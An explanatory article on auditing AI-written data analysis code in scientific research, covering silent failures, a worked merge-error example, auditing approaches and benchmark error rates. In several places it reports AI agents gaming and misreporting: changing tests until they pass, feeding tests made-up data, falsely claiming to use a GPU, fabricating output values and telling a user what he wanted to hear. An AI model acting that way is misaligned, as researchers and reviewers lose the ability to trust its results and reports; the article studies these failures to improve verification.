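# Auditing data analysis code written by AI in scientific research

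## What it means to audit analysis code

Most quantitative results in science come from *analysis code*, the scripts that load data files, clean and combine them, and fit a statistical model to the resulting data. For decades, researchers, students or paid assistants wrote these scripts. Language models now write them too, and many systems built on these models also run the code they write. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first such systems to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025.

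A *code audit* is a check on a scientific result through the code behind it. An auditor can rerun the code, read it, test it, or write new code for the same analysis without looking at the old. The usual alternative is to judge whether the result itself is believable, and scientists have always done some of both. AI-written code changes the situation because a researcher who receives a finished script and a result may not know what is in the script, while someone who wrote it line by line more or less would. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky is impressed by Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, but warns that an author who hands over the execution may not know what the agent did or left undone.

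### What a data-analysis agent does

A *data-analysis agent* is a language model that writes analysis code, runs it and revises it based on the output until it stops on its own, whereas a plain chatbot only writes the code. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) makes the same distinction when comparing the two.

Gunsilius and colleagues describe a typical session with an AI agent. A researcher who wants to know how the minimum wage affects employment puts the datasets in a folder, starts the agent, types in the question, points to the files and outlines a research design. The researcher may give detailed instructions, with a named estimator and a file describing the structure of the data, or may just ask the agent to find something interesting. The agent opens the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and reports an estimate.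 Pepinsky lists similar steps for a question about education and political participation, and adds that if the user doesn't name a statistical model, the agent guesses one, usually correctly in his experience.

Engineers describe the middle of this process as a loop. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), a task consists of a question, a data file, an optional description of the data and an answer. The agent reaches the answer by repeating a cycle of thought, action and observation. In the thought, the agent reasons about what to do next, based on the whole session so far. The action is either the final answer or code in Python or SQL, a language for querying databases. The observation is the result of running the code, such as a table or an error message. Because the description of the data is optional, an agent may have to work out what a column means from its name and values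 alone.

The rule that decides when an agent stops revising its code matters to an auditor. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a data-science agent that first writes a plan in words, with the variables, filters, merges and statistical model it will need, and then turns the plan into code. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message along with the question and the plan, and tries again until the code runs without crashing and produces a number, even if that number is wrong. Other agents do more, and *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of the field, lists verification and repair among the recurring functions of such systems. Still, an agent can only repair the problems it detects, and a crash is much easier to detect than a mean that is somewhat too high.

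### How many researchers use them

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents, defined as using one from the command line more than once a week. Adoption was highest among economists, at 39%, compared with 25% among political scientists and 6% or lower in public health, education and communication. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, and less than half that share of tenured professors did. Of the agent users, 97% had AI write code for them.

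Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, recruited the survey's respondents for a study that offered them accounts on its own service, so people already curious about such tools were more likely to answer. Anthropic expects the respondents to be heavier users than the people who ignored the email. The wording of the question, however, lowers the measured use, because it leaves out anyone who works with an agent only through a desktop app. The survey also dates from early 2026, and this field changes quickly, so the numbers may be out of date.

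*The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) found that only 58 of 18,247 scientific software repositories (0.32%) had adopted coding agents. That count misses the scripts written for a single paper, which often stay on a researcher's laptop. Usage logs are a closer measure of that work. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the August and September sessions in Claude's ordinary apps and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. These are shares of sessions, not of scientists, but they suggest that about half of researchers' use of coding agents is for data analysis.

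Checking already takes up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used some form of AI every day. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week but also spending substantial time verifying AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the chat logs of 1,819 academic scientists and found that they followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for instance to ask for a check or a revision. Most of those messages concerned reading and writing rather than data, and the logs don't include checks that scientists made elsewhere.

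### Loud failures, silent failures and reproducibility

In a *loud failure*, the code stops with an error or finishes without returning a complete result. In a *silent failure*, the code runs to the end and returns a plausible but wrong result. Galiani and colleagues use these terms, and in their tests, letting the AI run and revise its code removed almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. One would expect this difference when revisions are guided by error messages, since silent failures don't produce any.

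A second distinction is between reproducibility and correctness. *Computational reproducibility* means getting the same numbers again from the same data and code. Correctness, for the purposes of a code audit, means that the code computes what the stated analysis calls for. Code can be reproducible without being correct. *AI is writing more research code*, a World Bank blog post (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), cites an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. About 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible, yet 26 contained substantive coding errors, such as duplicate observations and wrongly coded treatment variables. Only 16 or 17 articles failed to reproduce, so at least nine of the 26 with substantive errors were reproducible.

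### A worked example

Suppose a trial has 50 treated people and 50 controls, with one score for each person. Among the treated, 40 people score 10 and 10 people score 20, so their mean is (40 × 10 + 10 × 20) / 50 = 12. The controls average 11, so the trial should report a difference of 1.

The scores are in a table with one row per person. A second table has one row per clinic visit, and the agent needs it for the name of each person's clinic. Ninety people came once. The ten treated people with high scores came three times each, because the trial's protocol asked them to return for monitoring. The agent then *merges* the two tables, which means joining them by matching rows on a shared identifier, here the person's number. The merged table has one row per visit, so each of those ten people appears in three rows, all with the same score of 20.

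| | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Treated rows with a score of 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Treated rows with a score of 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Treated mean | 600/50 = 12 | 1,000/70 = 14.29 |
| Control rows | 50 | 50 |
| Control mean | 11 | 11 |
| Difference | 1 | 3.29 |
| Total rows | 100 | 120 |

The script takes the mean over rows, so the ten high scorers each count three times. The reported difference is 3.29, more than three times the correct value.

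The error also makes the result look statistically significant. The treated group's scores have a standard deviation of 4. If the controls' scores do too, both the correct and the wrong difference have a standard error of about 0.8. Few readers would take the correct difference of 1 for an effect, but the wrong difference of 3.29 is about four standard errors from zero, which most journals would treat as strong evidence.

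The size and direction of the change in the result depend on who has the extra rows. If ten of the low scorers had come three times instead, the treated mean would be 800/70 = 11.43 and the difference would shrink to 0.43. If all 50 treated people had come three times, the mean would stay at 12, and the only harm would be that the sample looked larger than it was.

The software raises no error, because analysts often have good reason to join a table of people to a table of visits. The only sign of trouble is that the result has 120 rows when it should have 100.

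The same mistake can even start out loud. Some merge commands let the analyst declare that each identifier must occur only once in both tables, and they stop with an error if it does not. Singh and colleagues point out that in Stata, a statistics package common in economics, a looser form of the command may then let the code run while matching records incorrectly. For an agent whose loop ends when the code runs, loosening the command is an easy way out, and it turns a loud failure into a silent one. (Merges are one source of silent failures among several.)

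### Four ways to audit the example

The easiest audit is to run the script again. It returns 3.29, as it did the first time, because the visits table still holds three rows for each of the same ten people. This confirms that the number comes from this code and these data, but not that it is right. The check is still useful because an agent's written summary could contain a figure left over from an earlier version of the script.

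Reading the script takes longer, but it can find the fault. One line merges the people with their visits by each person's number, and a later line takes the means. A reader who asks whether that number is unique in both tables has nearly found the mistake. But the merge looks ordinary, and the code does not show that ten people came three times. That fact is in the visits table or in the memory of someone who knows how the trial ran, so a reader with only the code can suspect the merge but cannot confirm that it is wrong.

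In programming, a test is code that checks whether some property of the data or the output is as expected and reports a failure if it isn't. The obvious test here is that the merged table should have 100 rows. It has 120, so the test fails, which makes a silent failure visible, including to the agent, which can then try to repair it. But somebody has to think of the test first, and some tests catch more errors than others. A row count would miss a merge that tripled one person and dropped two others, since the total would still be 100. A test that every person appears exactly once would catch both this error and the extra rows.

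The remaining operation, *re-implementation*, means writing new code for the same analysis from its description, without seeing the original code. A second analyst receives the two tables and the instruction to compare the mean scores of treated and control participants. If she never opens the visits table, which the comparison does not need, she gets 1 instead of the original 3.29. The disagreement does not show which number is wrong. Somebody has to trace it back to the merge, though comparing the two versions' row counts would lead there fairly quickly. But if she also wants the clinic names, she may make the same merge and get 3.29, and the two versions would then agree on a wrong answer.

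A referee who does none of this and reads only that treated participants scored 3.29 points higher than controls would find the result plausible. The treated scores run from 10 to 20, the researchers expected the treatment to help, and a working treatment could produce a gap of about three points. She could reject a treated mean of 140 on a scale that ends at 20, but she could not tell from plausibility alone whether the difference should be 3.29 or 1, because the trial could have produced either. If the paper reports a sample size of 120 and she remembers that the trial enrolled 100 people, she may catch the mistake, but by comparing those numbers she has begun an audit. The agent's own commentary is not much help either. Pepinsky found in several test cases that Claude Code interpreted basic regression results incorrectly but provocatively, and it seemed to him to be guessing what he wanted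 to hear.

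## Five views on how AI-written analyses should be checked

In the clinic example, an auditor could catch the mistake by reading the script, testing the merged table or writing the analysis again. Researchers disagree about who should do this work and how. Some want a scientist to review an agent's code at every step. Others think knowledge of the subject matters more than the ability to read code. Some would have software do the checking, some would never let the agent touch the data, and some would run the whole analysis many times and report how much the results vary. A lab can combine these approaches, as some of their advocates do, but they rest on different ideas about where analyses go wrong.

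### Reviewing the code at every step

Seto (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research*, compares a data-analysis agent to a junior trainee. In a traditional research group, a student writes the code and organises the results, and a senior investigator reviews the work and asks for changes before anyone builds on it. Seto would have the agent take the student's place, querying databases, cleaning tables and drafting statistical code, with the investigator approving each output before the agent starts on the next. If the investigator checked only the finished result, an error in an early table would already have spread to everything after it.

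This works because an agent that analyses data in R or Python produces a script for each stage, which the investigator can read, correct, run again and later publish. Seto adds that researchers know an expert should verify each step but sometimes skip this when time is short. With a checkpoint, the analysis can't continue until the check is done.

Seto acknowledges that the comparison with a trainee is imperfect, because an agent is not accountable for its work and does not gain experience over time. If anything, this strengthens the case for checkpoints, since an agent may start the next project having learned nothing from its supervisor's corrections, and she may not be able to check it less over time as she could a good student. Seto thinks the reviewer needs both subject knowledge and *programming literacy*, the ability to read code and say what it does, because he needed both to correct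 an agent's errors in his own study of contaminated sites. He proposes written checklists to help investigators who are still learning either one.

Someone who reads the code later must also determine whether the published script produced the published number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, found that 83% of them release their code, but only 38% release the execution logs and random seeds (the settings that fix a program's random draws) that would let an outsider confirm the run. An investigator who runs each script herself at each checkpoint, as Seto did outside the agent's session, avoids this problem for her own work.

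### What the published rules ask for

Three lists of rules for AI-assisted research code appeared in the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* between July and October 2026. *Twelve quick tips for AI-assisted coding in science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) expands a 2025 preprint by the same group, *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*. Co-author Russell Poldrack had already summarised the ten rules for neuroscientists in *AI-assisted coding*, published in The Transmitter. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) is written for environmental scientists, and *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs in computational biology* (Auslander, 2026) is for people who analyse biological data.

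According to all three lists, a researcher should understand the problem before using AI-written code for it, know that code can run and still be wrong, test the code on awkward cases, and keep confidential data out of AI tools unless she has permission to share them.

Poldrack learned the value of background knowledge from a failed attempt to have Claude Code rewrite a standard brain-imaging tool to run on his Mac's graphics processor, a subject he knew little about. He soon had a working app, but a quick test showed that it was much slower than the original and did not use the graphics processor, although the agent had claimed it did. It took several hours of debugging to discover that the algorithm he had supplied could not work on that processor.

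Bridgeford and colleagues give the most detailed procedure. The researcher writes a plan, divides it into phases that she can test separately, and finishes one phase before starting the next, saving a version each time so she can go back. Wherever possible, she writes her own tests before the agent writes the code. This is meant to prevent what they call a "paper test", which passes without checking anything. An agent may feed a test made-up data, or change the test itself until it passes. In the clinic example, a researcher who required the merged table to have 100 rows might find that the agent had changed the required number to 120. She therefore has to read the tests as well as the code. They also recommend a review by a collaborator or lab member, because human reviewers often give different feedback from AI reviewers, particularly on matters specific to the field.

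The lists differ most over how much the researcher must be able to do without AI.

| | Bridgeford and colleagues | King and colleagues | Auslander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Background in the field and fluency in one programming language | Subject expertise, or a collaborator who has it | Ability to devise the solution without AI |
| What to check | The code and the tests | Inputs, edge cases and intermediate results | Every line |
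| Statistical method | Researcher must be able to defend it | Researcher must know which methods suit the task | Researcher chooses the test before the analysis; AI may suggest options |
| AI as a reviewer | Useful for finding gaps in the tests | One model can write the code and another review it | Useful for finding bugs, but a person must verify them |

Auslander takes the strictest view, that researchers should use AI-written code only if they could have worked out the algorithm themselves, so that the AI saves them time without making their decisions. They should be able to verify that the code carries out a decision they have already made. By this standard, they should not leave the choice of statistical test to a model. Auslander also opposes leaving that choice to a model because AI makes it easy to try one analysis after another until something comes out significant (p-hacking). Ben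 Dichter, who runs a neuroscience software consultancy, takes a similar view of responsibility in The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?*. He wants every line of code in a project to have a specific person who can defend it to reviewers.

Bridgeford and colleagues wrote their tips for software that people will use more than once, and explicitly excluded one-off scripts. Much analysis code is written for a single paper, so applying all twelve tips may be more work than the researcher thinks the code deserves. They reply in part that good practice now takes less work, since AI can draft much of the documentation and testing code.

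### More code than anyone can read

Step-by-step review assumes that someone can read the code. In *Vibe coding with AI agents is not for scientists*, a June 2025 post on the Bluecology blog, an ecological modeller doubts that most researchers can. "Vibe coding" means making software from prompts, with little or no human-written code. The modeller asked an agent for the mean number of turtle nests per night. Field teams had gone out every night for three months but had recorded only the nests they found, so nights without nests did not appear in the data. The agent divided the total by the number of dates in the file. If the teams had found 60 nests on 30 of 90 nights, this method would give 2 nests per night instead of the correct 0.67.

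The fix takes only a few lines, but the researcher has to find the problem first, and agents tend to write much more code than the task needs. When the modeller asked GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, for a multivariate analysis, it first wrote an entire script, including a custom function, just to load seven packages. The typical R user knows enough to analyse her data and make some plots, but hundreds of lines like these would overwhelm her.

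Seascapemodels' *Do AI coding agents save scientists time?* (2026) reports that the best models can now complete entire ecological analyses in which all the code works, but with a decent chance of subtle logical errors. Barnes (2026) writes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that an agent can write thousands of working lines in minutes, while a person may need days or weeks to validate them.

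The usual advice is to ask for less code at a time. The Bluecology blog post suggests checking and redirecting the agent after each step, and stopping whenever the code goes beyond what the researcher understands. Bridgeford and colleagues recommend working in phases, which serves the same purpose, and interrupting an agent that is heading the wrong way. The researcher can also ask for checks inside the code, such as whether the number of samples matches what she expects.

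Short steps make each piece of code readable, and the researcher still remembers what she asked for when she reads it. But the total amount of code may be just as large unless she also insists on simpler code, and stopping to read each piece uses up some of the time the agent saved. Short steps also don't help a referee, who receives the finished code all at once.

### Knowing the subject rather than the code

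If an agent programs better than the researcher does, her time may be better spent on something else. Pepinsky warns in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that AI models make things up, but he finds that Claude Code writes and runs analysis code better and faster than he can. He attributes this to the difference between retrieving information, where a model may produce something that merely sounds right, and completing a task such as writing an analysis script, where it applies the rules of a programming language to the user's instructions.

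That explanation applies better to the code's syntax than to its meaning. The turtle script was valid R but still gave the wrong mean. It also shows why subject knowledge might matter more. Spotting the error requires knowing that field teams do not record empty nights, and auditing the clinic data requires knowing that the trial called some patients back for monitoring. A professional programmer might not know either of these facts.

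In *Agents amplify expertise and ignorance*, Ma (2026) writes that the agent made his years of experience as a data scientist matter more, and he thinks the best way to get more out of such tools is still to become an expert in something real. King and colleagues note that weak programming skills have long kept people out of environmental research. They expect AI to move the bottleneck to research design and scientific thinking, so that the ability to frame a problem and direct an AI may become more valuable than fluency in programming. In neuroscience, Dichter writes in The Transmitter, spike sorting (working out which neuron produced which electrical signal) used to require deep expertise in signal processing, and now any researcher who can describe the experimental setup can do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) similarly found in usage data that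 people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks at close to the rate of engineers.

A subject expert can check an analysis largely by examining its data. King and colleagues describe how a team did this for the Wildfire Resilience Index, which combines satellite images, vegetation data and social statistics to measure how well communities and landscapes withstand wildfire. A scientist with more than ten years' experience led the project, and a ten-member working group supplied further expertise. At every stage the team plotted the distribution of scores, mapped the intermediate outputs and compared variables with each other to catch anomalies before they reached later steps. It also decided explicitly how to handle missing values instead of relying on the software's defaults.

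But the lead scientist also reviewed code, and Dichter, though optimistic, calls the ability to read and critique code essential. So the disagreement is mostly about priorities. A lab that cannot find both skills in one person has to decide which it needs more, and Auslander would not let someone with only the first use AI-written code in research.

### Letting software do the checking

One argument for automated checking is that there are too few people to check analyses by hand. Before AI agents, a plausible analysis took enough time and skill to produce that peer review could at least partly keep up. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that data-analysis agents can now produce publishable claims faster than science can verify them. It proposes that researchers use agents to try to refute results, not just to find positive ones.

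If people cannot read everything, they can still decide what counts as correct and have a program apply that standard every time. In *Research with AI Agents* (2026), people oversee the criterion for checking code instead of individual lines. For example, they consider whether a test that an agent wrote for itself checks the right thing. Researchers can also validate a tool once, if its task is fixed, and then reuse it. The paper's example of automated testing is SPARK, which ran each piece of generated code on ten small sections of a tissue slide. When the code failed, a second agent received the error message and could revise the code up to three times. These tests checked only whether the code ran and how long it took, so the faulty clinic merge would have passed them.

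Barnes, an astronomer, goes further and checks the tests themselves through mutation testing. Someone deliberately breaks the code, for instance by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and confirms that at least one test then fails. In the clinic example, a researcher could duplicate one patient's row, which should make the test that every patient appears exactly once fail. If it still passes, the test is faulty. Barnes considers this check especially important when a single agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges whether the tests are good enough. The method is slow, and its results can be ambiguous because some deliberate changes don't affect the output.

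Barnes has also built an open-source program, vaibify, around these ideas. It keeps the agent in an isolated part of the computer and by default checks the project's files every five seconds. If the agent rewrites the script for step 2 without reporting it, the researcher can see that a result in step 8 is out of date. She is supposed to examine plots and data files but need not read the code. Barnes built vaibify itself the same way. Agents wrote all of it, partly in JavaScript, a language he does not know, and tens of thousands of tests checked their work. He reports that it mostly works.

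For readers of finished papers, Barnes proposes a scale of trust with six levels:

1. The code and data are consistent and under version control, with tests that ideally cover at least 95% of the code.
2. The authors publish the data and declare how they used AI.
3. They publish instructions for reproducing the results exactly, and have done so themselves.
4. They publish the full history, including the prompts, back to the raw data.
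5. A researcher builds the analysis again with a different agent and gets results within limits that the authors set in advance.
6. Independent researchers publicly confirm that they have done the same.

The scale measures how well researchers kept track of what the AI did. Barnes points out that even at the top of the scale, different agents may have introduced identical bugs, or the data may be bad. *Research with AI Agents* describes a different limit. Once an analysis combines information from several databases, there may be no criterion that software could use to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a person has to review it.

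### Confining the agent to reasoning

A lab can also keep the agent away from the data altogether. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, let a language model suggest hypotheses, criticise research designs and interpret results, while fixed R code prepares the data and computes the estimates. A researcher must give approval at three points, when she chooses the research question, reviews the identification strategy (the argument for why a comparison reveals a cause rather than just a correlation), and decides whether to publish. She makes the first two decisions before she sees the final estimates.

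Part of the argument is that an agent can try thousands of statistical models in search of a significant result, rather than the handful a person could. Scientists already guard against this with preregistration, committing to a plan before seeing the results, but it is usually voluntary and hard to sustain. In this workflow, bypassing the commitment takes deliberate effort. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on how people divide the work as well as on the quality of the model. In their experiment, the same model failed 72% of the time without these restrictions and 16% of the time with them.

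They also work out how a researcher should spend her limited attention. For each part of a project, she can put some of her effort into an approval point for that part and the rest into general oversight. The best share for the approval point is

share = ln(c × n × g / o) / g

where n is the number of candidate outputs from which the agent picks the best, g and o measure how productive her effort is at the approval point and in general oversight, and c measures how tightly the quality of the candidates clusters. With g = 2 and both o and c equal to 1, one candidate calls for 35% of her effort, and three candidates call for 90%. When c × n × g is no larger than o, the share is zero and she should leave that part automated, so the model does not recommend human approval everywhere. But it assumes from the start that extra candidates create a burden which only effort at the approval point can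 reduce. It makes the reasoning precise without being evidence for it.

*Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) shares the aim but divides the work differently. It takes database systems as its model and would leave versioning, re-running and verification to predictable software. People would still form hypotheses, interpret results and choose the next experiment, whereas Zhu and colleagues let the language model do much of this under supervision.

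An auditor can check fixed code once and rely on it in many projects, but a bad merge in that code would damage all of them. Someone also has to write the code for each kind of analysis. Zhu and colleagues concede that a step such as choosing variables involves both reasoning and computation.

### Running the analysis many times

Even a correct script reflects *analytic choices*, decisions that the data do not settle, such as which cases to exclude. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) argues that readers should judge a result by its place among all the analyses that someone could reasonably have reported. An estimate of 3 is much more reassuring if the reasonable alternatives run from 2.5 to 3.5 than if they run from −2 to 3. The proposed method, the Agentic Bootstrap, has agents run and log many plausible analyses so that readers can see this range. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*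 (2026) found such variation in practice, with separate AI runs on the same data often disagreeing about whether the hypothesis had support.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gives the procedure step by step. One agent reads the original code, writes its own version of the main estimation and tries to reproduce every headline number, explaining any difference. A second agent lists all the plausible options for each analytic choice, with the exact files, columns and formulas. This agent must cover at least eleven kinds of choice, from the definition of the outcome to the time window, and include options that may be wrong. Only a separate auditor may judge the options, so a doubtful one stays on the list until the auditor has considered it.

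Even two options for each of eleven choices make 2,048 combinations. Nobody will read that many scripts, so this approach needs some automated checking. Repetition also does little about a mistake that most runs share, such as the clinic merge. If only half of the runs made that mistake, the reported results would range from 1 to 3.29, and a reader might think both ends were equally reasonable when one of them came from a bug.

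### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on things that researchers can measure, such as how often agents get an analysis wrong and how many of their errors are silent. If silent errors are rare, line-by-line review takes more effort than it is worth for most projects. It also matters whether the errors are visible in the code or only in the data, whether re-running a script would expose them, and how often separate agents make the same ones.

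The case for human review depends on whether people who read code notice its mistakes. The case for subject knowledge depends on whether an expert who cannot program catches more of them than a programmer who does not know the field. Advocates of automated checking need to show that software finds the errors that matter without raising more false alarms than researchers can handle. Finally, if competent analyses with no coding mistakes still produce very different results, even a perfect audit of one script cannot fully establish whether its result is reliable.

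## How often AI agents get data analysis wrong

Published error rates for data-analysis agents range from about 2% to nearly 70%. The strongest models make few mistakes on tasks with complete instructions and one correct answer. They do worse, sometimes much worse, when they have to find the right data or decide what a result means. Error rates also depend on how answers are scored. In one test, clearer instructions about answer format raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

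### Econometric tasks

In a working paper from August 2026, Galiani and colleagues gave six models 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python. The models succeeded 84% of the time as chatbots, which only wrote the script, and 97% of the time as agents. In an earlier version, they tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna and reported success rates of 79% for chatbots and 97% for agents, which Singh and colleagues still quote.

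Most of the agents' remaining failures were silent, so a researcher would usually get no warning when an agent's result was wrong. The agents' results were still more reliable than the chatbots', as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the agents eliminated all of the chatbots' loud failures and half of their silent ones, which is roughly what the study found. The 3% of agent runs that still failed would then all be silent failures, and the chatbots would have failed silently in 6% of runs and loudly in 10%. A complete result from a chatbot would therefore be wrong about 7% of the time (6 in 90), compared with 3% for an agent.

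Most of the improvement came from letting the chatbot revise its script. The agents' results also varied less between the six models and depended less on the programming language and on whether the prompt included a related code example. An agent's run cost 3.4 times as much as a chatbot's, but each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model, so few researchers would have reason to choose the chatbot to save money.

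A failure rate of 3% per task can still add up over a project. If analyses had 20 such steps and each step failed independently, 46% of them would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.97²⁰). This is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and an agent may notice an early mistake when a later result looks odd. But it helps explain why error rates are higher for longer tasks, including writing entire papers. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a check that found severe errors in 842 of 1,000 papers written by AI agents.

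### Questions that span several files

A much higher rate comes from an audit of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plan as it works. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) reports its results on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. KramaBench has 104 tasks in six fields, from archaeology to wildfire research, and the agent usually has to find the relevant files in a large, mixed collection. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not a frontier model.

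DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. It delivered nothing in 84 runs and something of substance in about 970, so these silent failures made up 41.8% of the results a researcher would have received.

Yan and colleagues gave each silent failure one main cause:

- The most common was the wrong scope or selection, at 17.6% of deliveries. The agent used the wrong source or the wrong part of the data.
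- Wrong transformations made up another 12.4%. In one task that called for two top-five rankings side by side, an agent merged them without specifying which rows belonged together and produced a table of 25 rows. The clinic merge would also fall into this category.
- Wrong calculations, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data accounted for the remaining 11.8% between them.

So the arithmetic was rarely the main problem. *BixBench3*, an August 2026 benchmark in computational biology, sorts failures along similar lines, with separate labels for misreading the input files, replacing the required method with another, and filling the output with invented or placeholder values.

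The 41.8% figure has biases in both directions. Yan and colleagues built a competing system, RADAR, which they report made 289 silent errors on the same tasks, so they had some reason to look hard for DS-STAR's failures. But they audited only the runs that scored zero, so the 405 exclude any result that earned partial credit despite a mistake. The mix of tasks affects the figure even more. On DABStep, DS-STAR answered 86.1% of the easy questions correctly but only 22.8% of the hard ones, which make up 84% of the benchmark.

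Human experts make mistakes on such tasks too. On KramaBench they scored 0.768 out of 1, compared with 0.484 for DS-STAR. The experts' scores ranged from 0.583 in archaeology to 1 in biomedicine.

### A hiring test and two research datasets

The World Bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world* reports how several AI tools did on an old version of the take-home coding test that the bank's Development Impact department uses to help select research assistants. GitHub Copilot, which could not run its code in this setup, scored 55.5% in R and 48.9% in Stata, about as well as a median applicant. The agents scored higher, with OpenAI's Codex getting 78% in R and 77% in Stata, and Claude Code getting 80% and 81%.

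The rubric rewards applicants for exploring an unfamiliar dataset, plotting its variables and dealing with outliers and missing values. The agents skipped many of these steps because the tasks didn't strictly require them, and they lost points for lack of care. This may or may not have led to wrong answers, so the result is not an error rate of about 20%. A Stata expert who reviewed one of the scripts found that it ran correctly but was needlessly complicated.

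AI agents made similar omissions in a test on fisheries data. Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* reports a test of four models on three tasks, with ten runs each, scored on the accuracy of the results and the quality of the code and report. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and two versions of Kimi K2, all from 2025 and well behind the current ones. In one task, the agents had to model how fish abundance depends on coral habitat. The predictors were strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Checking for such correlation is standard practice, but none of the agents did it. The researchers had deliberately left this check out of the instructions.

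Explicit instructions didn't always prevent errors either. In a task on how much catch a fishery can expect from each young fish, both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality to the first age class, although the instructions told them not to. This error changed the catch estimates that fishery managers would use. Accuracy also varied a lot between runs of the same task, so one accurate run is weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

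The most detailed record of individual runs comes from Wu, Fu and colleagues in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, September 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a retinal disease, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The reference answers came from an earlier published study of the same data and its R script. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the outcomes of interest, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan. One of the runs with a detailed plan failed completely, which left 17 finished analyses.

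The agent's accuracy varied by measure. All 17 analyses gave nearly identical median times to each outcome, but only nine included the right number of eyes in the first analysis. The main hazard ratio, which measures how much sooner eyes with better initial vision reached a good level of sight, was right in 11 analyses after converting five results from an unusual scale. Reviewers had no complaints about eight of the 17 written summaries.

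In seven of the nine runs without a detailed plan, the agent got the wrong number of eyes because it used a strict inequality (such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"), which wrongly excluded 184 of 5,978 eyes. The agent made this mistake in all six runs with two of the three Claude products that the researchers tested, so comparing those six runs with each other would have shown perfect agreement.

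The detailed plan mostly fixed this but introduced a different error. It included instructions to arrange the data over time and to leave the number of injections out of the model, with the reason for leaving it out. Every run that arranged the data this way still included the number of injections. Four of the eight finished runs then reported a hazard ratio between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43. The agent got the hazard ratio right more often without the detailed plan, though with nine runs of each kind the difference could be due to chance.

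### How much the agent has to work out

The clinical result is an exception, because agents usually do better when researchers give them more information. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, tested this in September 2026 with 30 questions, including one about the gap between women's and men's unemployment, using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning turned off, wrote the code in three runs per question. Every question named the right dataset, but Eurostat labels its categories with short codes. The model selected the wrong data in 39 of 90 runs without a description of these codes, and in four runs with the description.

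Other researchers have given agents different kinds of help. *DARE* (2026) compares ten models on statistical tasks with and without a tool that looks up R documentation. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in November on 56 brain-imaging tasks. The agent received a protocol listing the tools, steps and settings in one version, and only the goal, the data and the required outputs in the other.

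| What the researchers added | Test | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the data's codes | Eurostat questions, Claude Sonnet 5 | 28% | 51% |
| R documentation | Statistical tasks, ten models | 32% | 62% |
| The right files | KramaBench, DS-STAR agent | 48% | 58% |
| A full protocol | Brain imaging, Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 99% |

The brain-imaging scores include partial credit. With the protocol, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 55 of the 56 tasks, and without it, its score fell by less than five points. Weaker models depended on the protocol much more. Without it, the eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost an average of 38 points, while the 11 closed models lost nine. The loss was largest on tasks with several processing steps.

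With documentation, the number of wrong runs in the R tests fell from 682 to 378 out of 1,000, but a wrong number or statistical result remained the most common failure. The documentation corrected 333 wrong runs, so about 29 others must have gone from right to wrong.

The choice of agent made a large difference even in the most completely specified task, where the code already exists. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on reproducing results from 54 papers, with three runs each. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, was right in 92% of R tasks, 94% of Stata tasks and all the Python tasks. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex ranged from 40% in Python to 69% in R, partly because it sometimes failed to run the code.

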